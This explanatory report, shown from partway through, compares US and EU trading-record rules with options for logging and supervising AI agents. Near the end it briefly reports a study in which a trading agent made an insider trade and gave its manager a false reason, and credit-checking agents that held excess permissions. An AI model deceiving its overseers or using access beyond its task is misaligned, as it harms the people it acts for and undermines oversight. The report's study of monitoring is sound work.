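The clocks are less precise than the timestamps suggest. Brokers must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, so two brokers' clocks can differ by up to 100 milliseconds. If Broker A's clock runs 40 milliseconds fast, Broker A could record sending the order at 10:00:00.060 while Broker B records receiving it at 10:00:00.031, apparently before it was sent. The route numbers show the right sequence here. But if two unrelated customers placed orders 30 milliseconds apart through different brokers, the timestamps could not establish who was first.

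### More than ten times the expected data

When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it underestimated both the volume of data and the cost of handling it.

| | 2016 expectation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Records a year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion in 2024 |
| Records per trading day | 58 billion | About 611 billion in 2024 |
| Annual operating cost | $55.8 million | $248 million in the first budget for 2025; $156 million in the budget for 2026 |

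The increase in volume explains most of the overspending. The 2016 figures imply a cost of about $3.80 per million records, while the original 2025 budget divided by the 2024 volume gives about $1.60. The CAT was cheaper per record than the SEC had expected, but it had to process far more records, and its rules required all of them to stay searchable for six years.

Options were a large part of the problem. Every time a share price moves, market makers (firms that continuously offer to buy and sell) update their quotes on hundreds of related options. The SEC calculates that the daily number of options quotes rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. In December 2024 the SEC let the CAT stop linking market makers' quotes into order histories and store some files more cheaply. The exchanges expected the changes to save $20 million in the first year and later raised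 the estimate to $30 million.

The exchanges drew up a plan that would have saved $70 million to $90 million a year, but did not submit it because brokers said parts of it would raise their own compliance costs. The version they did submit would save an estimated $55 million to $73 million.

### Taking the names out

The original plan would have stored people's names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers in the CAT alongside their trades. Critics objected that this would let the government watch the finances of millions of people not suspected of wrongdoing, and that the data would attract hackers. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) quotes Chris Iacovella, head of the American Securities Association, a trade group for smaller financial firms, calling the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information".

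The SEC gave way in stages on the collection of personal data. In March 2020 it dropped the requirement to collect individuals' social security numbers, full birth dates and account numbers. In February 2025 it did the same for Americans' names, addresses and years of birth. In January 2026 it made these exemptions permanent, extended them to foreigners and companies, and allowed the exchanges to delete any such data already in the Consolidated Audit Trail.

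A regulator who finds a suspicious pattern now sees only a customer ID and has to ask the broker for the name, usually through the electronic blue sheets. Blue sheets still include a customer's name, address, taxpayer number and employer. The government can obtain the same personal details as before, but only by asking about particular trades. This slows an investigation of many customers at several brokers, but a thief who copied the CAT would no longer get a list of who owns what.

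The exchanges have also asked for comments on abolishing the customer ID. That would hurt investigators much more than removing the names, because they could no longer tell that orders at two brokers came from the same person without asking both brokers.

### Who pays, and for how long?

The exchanges ran the CAT, but brokers feared paying for most of it. In 2023, the SEC approved a funding model that would split the fee on each trade equally among the buyer's broker, the seller's broker, and either the exchange or FINRA. The exchanges and FINRA could pass their third on to brokers. The American Securities Association and Citadel Securities, a large market maker, challenged the model in court.

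In July 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit annulled the SEC's order. It found that the SEC had not justified letting brokers bear nearly the whole cost and had relied on an outdated economic analysis. The decision left the CAT running but without a settled way to pay for it. The SEC approved a new funding model on 16 March 2026, and opponents challenged it in the same court within days. Another lawsuit, in Texas, challenges the SEC's authority to require the CAT at all.

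The SEC also let the exchanges keep data for less time. Rule 613 required them to keep it for at least five years, and the CAT's plan required six. In September 2025 the SEC allowed them to delete data after five years and to move data older than three years into slower storage. The exchanges then proposed deleting most data after three years and market makers' options quotes after six months. The SEC approved the package, with changes, on 27 March 2026. Deloitte's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan Related to Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) notes that the approval included relief from the general rule on how long exchanges must keep records.

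A three-year limit makes slow investigations harder. The SEC generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so the CAT could delete evidence while a case is still possible, unless someone has copied it. Prosecutors charged Sarao almost five years after the flash crash. His orders were in futures, but a similar case in shares could depend on data that no longer exists in the CAT. Regulators could use brokers' own records, but they would have to return to the piecemeal requests the CAT was supposed to replace.

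### The SEC offers to run it

On 16 April 2026 the SEC asked the public to comment on nearly every aspect of the CAT, including its purpose, funding, security and effect on civil liberties. *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says* (Roland, 2026) reports that the SEC received hundreds of comments. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, a trade group for brokers and banks, blames the CAT's governance for "insular decision making" and overspending. SIFMA wants Congress to pay for the CAT through the SEC's budget.

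The SEC largely agreed. On 20 November it proposed to rescind Rule 613 and run the CAT itself. Under a new Rule 17a-26, exchanges and brokers would send substantially the same data directly to the SEC or an organisation it chooses. The 29 exchanges and associations would no longer manage the CAT together, and Congress would fund it. Firms would still have to keep most clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, with one second allowed for events recorded by hand. They would also have to check the clocks before markets open and keep the results for three years. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) gives 25 January 2027 as the deadline for comments. Rule 613 remains in force in the meantime.

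The proposal would make one body responsible for both setting the CAT's requirements and paying for them. Currently, the SEC sets the requirements but the industry pays, so the SEC has had little reason to ask whether a feature is worth its cost. The SEC might have dropped next-day linking sooner if it had had to pay for it from its own budget.

Public funding has its own risks. Congress could cut the budget in any year, even for reasons unrelated to the CAT. The industry may still end up paying, because the SEC recovers its budget through fees on share sales.

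Moving the data to the SEC doesn't guarantee its security either. Randall reports that a lapse in the SEC's handling of sensitive data had strengthened calls to remove investors' identifiers from the CAT. The American Securities Association nevertheless welcomed the proposal. With the names removed, it seems less worried about direct government control than about the exchanges' ability to spend its members' money.

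### Naming the algorithm in Europe

Rule 613 requires codes for brokers, exchanges and customers but not for trading algorithms. The European Union went further with MiFID II, a package of market rules that took effect in January 2018. When a firm reports a trade to its national authority, it must identify the person or algorithm that decided to make the trade and the person or algorithm that decided how to carry it out.

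Suppose an algorithm at a Dutch trading firm decides to buy 10,000 shares, and an employee chooses the exchange. The firm's report includes its LEI, the algorithm's code in the investment decision field, and the employee's code in the execution field. If several people were involved, the firm names the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it set in advance.

The firm chooses the identification code for each algorithm. It must give each algorithm a different code, use that code in every market and never reuse it for another algorithm. A supervisor can therefore pick out every trade by one algorithm, see when its behaviour changed and ask the firm about it. But the code has no meaning outside the firm, so if two firms license the same software from a vendor, they will report it under different codes, and the supervisor may not realise that the same product caused trouble at both.

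Reports to European authorities also cover only completed trades. Exchanges must keep records of all orders, including cancelled ones and the codes attached to them, for five years and hand them over on request. An investigator looking for a spoofer who used several exchanges has to collect and combine each exchange's records, which the CAT does automatically for US shares. European supervisors therefore get better information about who or what made each decision, while American ones get a more complete record of each order.

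The European clock rules are also stricter for the fastest traders.

| | Maximum error in the US | Maximum error under MiFID II in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency trading firm | 50 milliseconds | 100 microseconds |
| Other electronic trading by a firm | 50 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |
| Orders handled by people | 1 second | 1 second |

A high-frequency firm's clock must be accurate to within 100 microseconds (0.1 milliseconds) in Europe, which is 500 times more accurate than the US requires. Two such European firms' clocks can therefore differ by at most 0.2 milliseconds, which would have been close enough to show which of the two customers in the earlier example came first. US exchanges must also meet the 100-microsecond standard, so the timestamps in the American data are least accurate for the part of an order's journey that takes place at brokers.

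### Where the LEI came from

The LEI, which GLEIF now wants to extend to AI agents, came out of the 2008 financial crisis. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed that September, it consisted of thousands of legal entities around the world. A contract with one Lehman subsidiary was not a claim on another, so other banks and their supervisors had to work out how much each entity owed or was owed. They struggled because databases recorded the same company under different names or internal codes.

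In 2011 the G20 governments asked the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, to prepare a worldwide identifier for organisations, the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI). They endorsed its plan in 2012, and the Board set up the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) in 2014. The last two of an LEI's 20 characters are calculated from the other 18, so software can detect most typing errors. The public register lists each organisation's official name and address and, since 2017, any parent companies it has to report. A bank can use the register to add up its contracts with every subsidiary of a group.

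Regulators began to require legal entity identifiers (LEIs) before the global system was ready. In 2012 the CFTC started requiring them in reports on swaps, a type of derivative, so firms used provisional codes at first. MiFID II then barred investment firms from making reportable trades for any client that was eligible for an LEI but didn't have one, a rule traders called "no LEI, no trade". This gave brokers a strong reason to make their clients comply. Many clients still lacked a code two weeks before the rule took effect, and the EU's markets authority allowed six months in which firms could apply on their clients' behalf, but the requirement remained in place.

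### Code without a subpoena

Regulators can see from trading records that an algorithm sold too fast, but not always why. In November 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). Much of it concerned safeguards such as limits on order size and tests of new software. The controversial part would have required firms that traded futures automatically to keep a repository of their source code, including past versions, and to treat it like their other business records, which CFTC and Justice Department staff can already inspect on request.

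The CFTC could already obtain code with a subpoena, which it usually issues in an investigation. If a firm thinks the demand is too broad, it can refuse, and the CFTC then has to persuade a court to enforce the subpoena. Regulation AT would have removed that step. It would also have let staff look at code without any particular suspicion, for instance to understand a strange price movement.

Firms objected strongly, and in November 2016 the CFTC issued a revised proposal. Staff would need a subpoena or a "special call", a demand that the commissioners had to approve. The revision also limited the rules to firms that traded an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day.

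| | 2015 proposal | 2016 special call | Subpoena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the demand | CFTC staff | The commissioners, by vote | Staff whom the commissioners have authorised to investigate |
| Requires an investigation | No | No | Usually |
| Firm can have a court review it before complying | No clear route | No clear route | Yes |

The last row of the table shows why the revision did not satisfy the critics. J. Christopher Giancarlo, a commissioner who voted against it and became head of the CFTC two months later, argued that a vote inside the agency was no substitute for letting the firm contest the demand before handing over its property.

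### Property, privacy and hackers

The first objection concerned property, because a trading firm's code can be its most valuable asset. A competitor who reads it can copy the strategy, or work out how the algorithm will respond to certain orders and trade against it. Ordinary business records, such as invoices, seldom give a competitor this kind of advantage.

Critics also objected on constitutional grounds. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, and in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers without giving the hotel a chance to object first. Defenders of Regulation AT could answer that courts allow more inspection in closely regulated industries, and that the CFTC already inspected futures traders' other records without a subpoena. The main dispute was whether source code belonged with those records,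 and no court ever decided it.

The other argument relied on the Fifth Amendment, which requires compensation when the government takes private property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property. But it found that a company can't reasonably expect full secrecy if it submits data knowing the government may disclose it. This made the argument stronger against disclosure than against confidential inspection.

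Apart from the constitutional argument, critics objected that hackers could steal trading code from the CFTC. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen personal records of more than 21 million people from its personnel office. A collection of many firms' trading code would have been another attractive target, and the CFTC had a much smaller budget for protecting it than the largest firms had. The critics gained another example in 2017, when the SEC revealed that hackers had broken into its own system for company filings. The SEC later charged a group of traders with making more than $4 million from the stolen information.

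Reading the code on a firm's premises, as auditors can do with model weights, would have reduced the danger of theft.

### Would the code have helped?

The failure of Knight Capital, a large US broker, shows both the value and the limits of reading code. On 1 August 2012, Knight's software sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. In about 45 minutes, it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and the firm lost over $460 million.

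The SEC later explained what had happened. A technician had installed Knight's new software on only seven of its eight servers. The new software reused a switch that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. When Knight turned the switch on, seven servers ran the new code and the eighth ran Power Peg. Power Peg kept sending orders because a change years earlier had disconnected the part that would have stopped it.

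To find the fault at Knight, an inspector would have needed the old code, the switch settings and a list of which version ran on which server, because they would have found nothing wrong in the new code alone. The repository of past versions that Regulation AT proposed would have supplied part of this. But the SEC reached its detailed explanation in 2013 without such a rule, which supports the critics' view that existing powers are enough after a failure. Those powers are less useful for finding such a fault beforehand, though a few government inspectors would probably not have noticed one unused function among all of Knight's code.

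The CFTC withdrew Regulation AT, including the revised proposal, in June 2020. It proposed a set of principles for electronic trading at the same time and made them final that December. The principles place the main duties on futures exchanges, which must have rules to prevent and limit disruptions from electronic trading, must check orders before they reach the market, and must promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. Exchanges can set those rules without reading a member's code. A limit on order size, for example, works no matter what produced the order. The CFTC kept its power to subpoena code in an investigation.

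Share-market regulators instead focused on the people who write the algorithms. Since January 2017, FINRA has required employees of its member firms to pass an exam and register if they are primarily responsible for designing or significantly changing a trading algorithm. Developers who pass can still make mistakes, but registration gives supervisors someone to question about an algorithm.

### Asking for a description instead

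European supervisors can ask for much of what a code inspection is meant to reveal without asking for the code. Under Article 17 of MiFID II, a firm must tell its national authority that it trades by algorithm. The authority can then demand, once or regularly:

- a description of the firm's trading strategies
- the limits within which its systems operate
- its main risk and compliance controls
- details of how it tests its systems

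High-frequency firms must also keep accurate records of all their orders, including cancelled ones, and provide them on request.

A description is easier for an official to understand than thousands of lines of code, and a thief can do less with it. This may be why the power met much less opposition than Regulation AT. But the firm writes the description, so it may leave out something embarrassing, or honestly describe what the software should do when the software does something else. A supervisor can use the algorithm codes to find the relevant orders, compare them with the description, and ask for more information if they don't match. Article 69 of MiFID II also gives national authorities access to any document or data they consider relevant, which could include source code, though the directive doesn't mention it explicitly.

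A description of Knight's trading strategies would not have revealed the danger. The firm had stopped using Power Peg in 2003, so an honest description in 2012 would have left it out. Questions about testing and controls would have been more likely to reveal it. The SEC found that Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check that new software had reached every server, and a supervisor could have discovered the omission without reading any code.

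## Which lessons from trading supervision apply to AI agents?

Some writers would apply the rules for trading records to AI agents with little change. *The Blueprint Already Exists*, a post by ssavitt, calls the match between the two problems "exact" because in both, software acts for someone else and an outsider must later work out why it acted as it did. The post also makes a business case for selling such record systems, so ssavitt has an interest in the comparison. The comparison holds up much better for some regulatory tools than for others.

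| Trading tool | Nearest counterpart for agents | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) | Verified identity of the operator | Well for companies, badly for private people |
| Code for a trading algorithm | Agent identifier | Partly, because an agent can change while its code stays the same |
| Audit trail of orders | Activity log | Well for links between firms, badly for the contents |
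| Source code | Model weights | Badly, because an inspector can read code but not weights |

### Testing the four matches

The legal entity identifier (LEI) carries over most easily, since a company can use the same code whether it trades shares or books hotels. But firms got LEIs because European brokers had to turn away clients without one. A Lisbon hotel has no duty to refuse an unidentified agent and would lose a booking if it did.

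Algorithm codes are designed for programs that stay the same until the firm changes them. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, explains why agents do not meet this condition. Vendors update the models they host, so a firm may be running a different version from the one it tested. Agents also keep memories that influence later decisions. In one experiment in the survey, researchers tampered with a trading agent's stored state, and the agent lost 61% of its money because the risk controls did not stop it. An agent's identifier must therefore link to a record of the model version, the instructions and the memory at the time of each action.

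The most useful part of the audit trail is how it links records. When one broker passes an order to another, they share a number for it, and the travel company, the airline and the hotel could do the same with each booking. However, Ren and colleagues point out that an order trail shows what an agent ordered but not why. With a conventional algorithm, a supervisor can look for the reason in the written rules. An agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for those rules. Ren and colleagues describe another experiment in which an agent made an insider trade and gave its manager a false reason.

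Source code is the weakest match between trading supervision and AI agents. ssavitt wants records complete enough to rerun a decision and check that the result is consistent. A study cited by Ren and colleagues found that leading models repeated their decisions on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time. The small models that were almost perfectly repeatable were right in only 20% to 42% of cases. If an auditor reruns the Lisbon booking and the agent stays within budget, the original log showing that it overspent could still be accurate. The auditor would have to run the case many times and report how often the agent overspends.

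The agent's scaffolding is the better counterpart to trading code, since people wrote it and an inspector can read it. Supervisors could also follow the European practice of asking companies to describe their systems. An opinion article in Advisor Perspectives (2026) proposes that regulators require information on trading agents' objectives, testing and trading limits, which is close to what Article 17 of MiFID II already lets European regulators demand. The same approach would work for a booking agent, although regulators would still be relying on the company's own description.

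### Why share orders were easier to record

The Consolidated Audit Trail took 14 years to build even though four conditions made the work easier. Investors normally need a licensed broker to buy listed shares. Brokers send orders to a limited number of venues. A firm can do only a few things with an order, such as receive it, pass it on, change it, cancel it or execute it. And the SEC has authority over all the brokers and exchanges involved. The audit trail does not cover futures, which are outside the SEC's authority.

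Agents generally meet none of these conditions. Nobody needs a licence to run one, and it can act through any website that lets it in. Its possible actions are as varied as the tools it can use. Authority is also divided. In *Beyond Training*, a study of how governments could supervise AI models in use, Ansari (2026) notes that a single request can involve a user, a provider, a chip maker and a data centre in four different countries.

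The contents of the records differ even more. A share order fits in a few fields: buy or sell, the share, the quantity, the price limit, the account and the time. The Lisbon customer might have written, "We need a ground-floor room because my husband is recovering from surgery, and please don't use my work email." That sentence contains medical information about the husband, who never used the agent.

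The SEC removed investors' names from the audit trail, even though the trail had never contained anything as private as people's requests to AI models. Ansari considers monitoring those requests legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting. Many countries require a court order before the state can read private messages, and messages to an agent seem to deserve no less protection. A continuous feed to a regulator is therefore much easier to defend for payments than for conversations.

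### Where could someone record what agents do?

Many agents do pass through a few points where a company already keeps records.

| Point | What it could record | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model API | The account, model version, time, inputs and outputs | What happened on other companies' systems; agents on other models |
| Cloud host | Who rents the computers and how much they use | Usually the content of the work; agents on private machines |
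| Payment network | Payer, payee, amount, time and approval | The customer's instructions; anything that involves no payment |
| Large platform | Logins, purchases and posts on its own site | Actions elsewhere; whether an account's user is a person or an agent |

Much of the necessary technology already exists. Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling models in use and found that 15 could build on existing commercial systems, such as those for billing and preventing abuse. Google's cloud service keeps the inputs and outputs of certain models, including some of Anthropic's, for 60 days, whatever the developer's own policy, so an investigator might find a copy there even if the developer has deleted its own. However, Ansari rated the methods mostly on the assumption that the company running the model cooperates. None of the 20 was adequate against a state that runs its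 own models and wants to hide what they do.

Payment networks are the closest thing agents have to a stock exchange. There are few of them, governments already regulate them, and a payment involves only a few kinds of event, such as approval, refusal and refund. Payment regulation also offers a better model than the Consolidated Audit Trail. Under anti-money-laundering rules, banks check their customers' identities, keep the records themselves and report suspicious transactions. Ansari regards this as the closest existing system to what AI needs and notes that it operates in more than 200 jurisdictions. It intrudes less on privacy because the state doesn't receive every transaction, but banks may miss suspicious ones.

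A payment record would also be little help in explaining the Lisbon case, because the card company would see charges of 1,150 and 1,450 euros but not the budget. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents that make payments, finds that even protocols that record agents' credentials and receipts do not leave enough evidence for full regulatory compliance.

The biggest difference from trading is that an agent can do a lot without going through any gatekeeper comparable to a broker. A trader who wants to avoid supervision still needs a broker to buy listed shares, but an agent running an open-weight model on a home computer can send a million emails without using a model API or cloud host. If the agent buys nothing, only the sites it visits can record what it does. Regulators could eventually get a nearly complete record of agents' purchases, but not of what they write.

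### What financial supervisors can already see

FINRA's 2026 oversight report for US brokers explicitly covers AI agents. ssavitt quotes the report's call for "prompt and output logs for accountability" and concludes that an agent's whole decision process now falls under SEC Rule 17a-4. That rule requires brokers to store electronic records so that nobody can change them unnoticed.

Ren and colleagues read the rule more narrowly, arguing that it governs a firm's books but does not settle whether an agent's prompts, memory changes and reasoning are records the firm must keep. Their reading is safer because FINRA's annual reports do not create new legal requirements. Ren and colleagues also found no supervisory text that prescribes a record format for agents.

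Even so, existing duties can expose problems that tests miss. The agents that Guda and colleagues built to check credit applicants resolved about four in five cases on the same day. Reviews of access rights then showed that the agents' accounts had far more permissions than their tasks required. The team also found that the agents were using an outdated policy and asking customers for unnecessary checks. US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the actual reasons, so the lender needed a record of what drove each decision. A travel company has no similar duty to explain why a customer's agent picked the wrong hotel.

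Supervision of AI agents inside financial firms still has large gaps. In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on managing models and left agents out of the new version, calling the technology "novel and rapidly evolving". Ren and colleagues report that British principles do cover AI models, and that Canada's will from May 2027.

Agents that belong to a broker's customers are harder to see. Adoni (2026), in *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, reports that brokers began connecting such agents to their platforms early this year. One broker, Robinhood, makes the customer responsible for all of an agent's design and behaviour. The broker knows the customer and receives the order, but the customer and the company that hosts the model hold the agent's instructions. The Consolidated Audit Trail would not show that an agent made the decision, and neither would Europe's algorithm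 codes, because they identify software inside the investment firm. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), no instrument governs what happens when someone delegates trading authority to an agent that calls other agents.

A financial firm may also be unable to answer a supervisor's questions about its own agent. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) compares British rules for finance, data protection and online platforms with the EU AI Act. It finds that regulators assume the firms they supervise understand and control their technology, but that suppliers now hold much of that knowledge and control.

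EU financial authorities already oversee some of these suppliers under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers technology companies that the authorities designate as critical to the financial sector. Their first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Should supervision start sector by sector?

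Finance is a good place to start because its supervisors can already find operators, inspect them and withdraw their licences. Bonabi (2026), in *AI Trading Doesn't Need New Rules. It Needs Better Governance*, argues that brokers must be able to explain every AI-driven trade from prompt to execution, but don't need a new rulebook. A supervisor could test within months whether brokers can do this, whereas a general law on agents would first require defining agents, finding their operators and creating an authority.

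A sector supervisor can also compare firms. In an experiment that Ren and colleagues cite, every agent passed its own check, but together the agents disadvantaged one group. No operator could have discovered this from its own logs. Similarly, *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) warns that if many agents depend on the same model, its failures can spread through the financial system.

The strongest argument against starting by sector is that agents work across sectors. The Lisbon booking involved travel, payments and personal data, and a financial supervisor would see only the charges. If each sector also designed its own log, investigators would have to convert and match records from separate systems, as they did before the Consolidated Audit Trail. The sectors could avoid much of this work by agreeing from the start on a few common fields, such as the operator, the model version and a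 shared reference for each hand-off.

Finance is also a poor example of how to regulate quickly. A timeline from Oxford Law Blogs (2025) shows that trading rules have consistently trailed the technology, with the last major European reform about a decade old. Regulating agents sector by sector would also reach the least supervised ones last, because they work where nobody needs a licence.

### Bank examiners and aircraft inspectors

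Aviation supervision is another possible model. In June, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed regulating the most advanced models the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with mandatory technical tests. This suits dangers that a test can reveal before release. But the hotel would still not know whose agent had made a booking, and a travel company's scaffolding could still apply the budget incorrectly even if the model had passed the test.

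By September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) was proposing to put outside evaluators inside AI developers permanently, with bank supervision as a precedent. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law scholar at the University of Wyoming, rejects the comparison. She told CNBC that bank examiners can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth or replace its managers (reported in 凤凰网, *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI*, 2026). Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report. Hill thinks they resemble an internal compliance department if the company chooses them and can ignore them. She also concedes that bank supervisors have missed major failures and that large firms can more easily afford constant supervision.

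*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) favors the banking model but wants to include the parts that Amodei left out. Developers would pay into a common fund so that none of them pays its own supervisor. Disagreements would escalate through fixed steps, with time limits, to someone outside the company who can halt a training run or a release. The paper acknowledges that having such powers is not enough. The Swiss supervisor raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

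*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) instead draws on the buffers and stress tests that regulators introduced after the 2008 financial crisis. It focuses on risks that build up at several developers at once, which examiners could miss if each watches only one company.

These proposals mainly cover developers, so they would complement records of what agents do, not replace them. An examiner inside OpenAI might have understood the warning signs in May, two months before the Hugging Face intrusion, but could not have seen the travel company's code. The banking model also works only if there is a firm to examine. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that "there is no company for a supervisor to sit inside" once a developer has published a model's weights.
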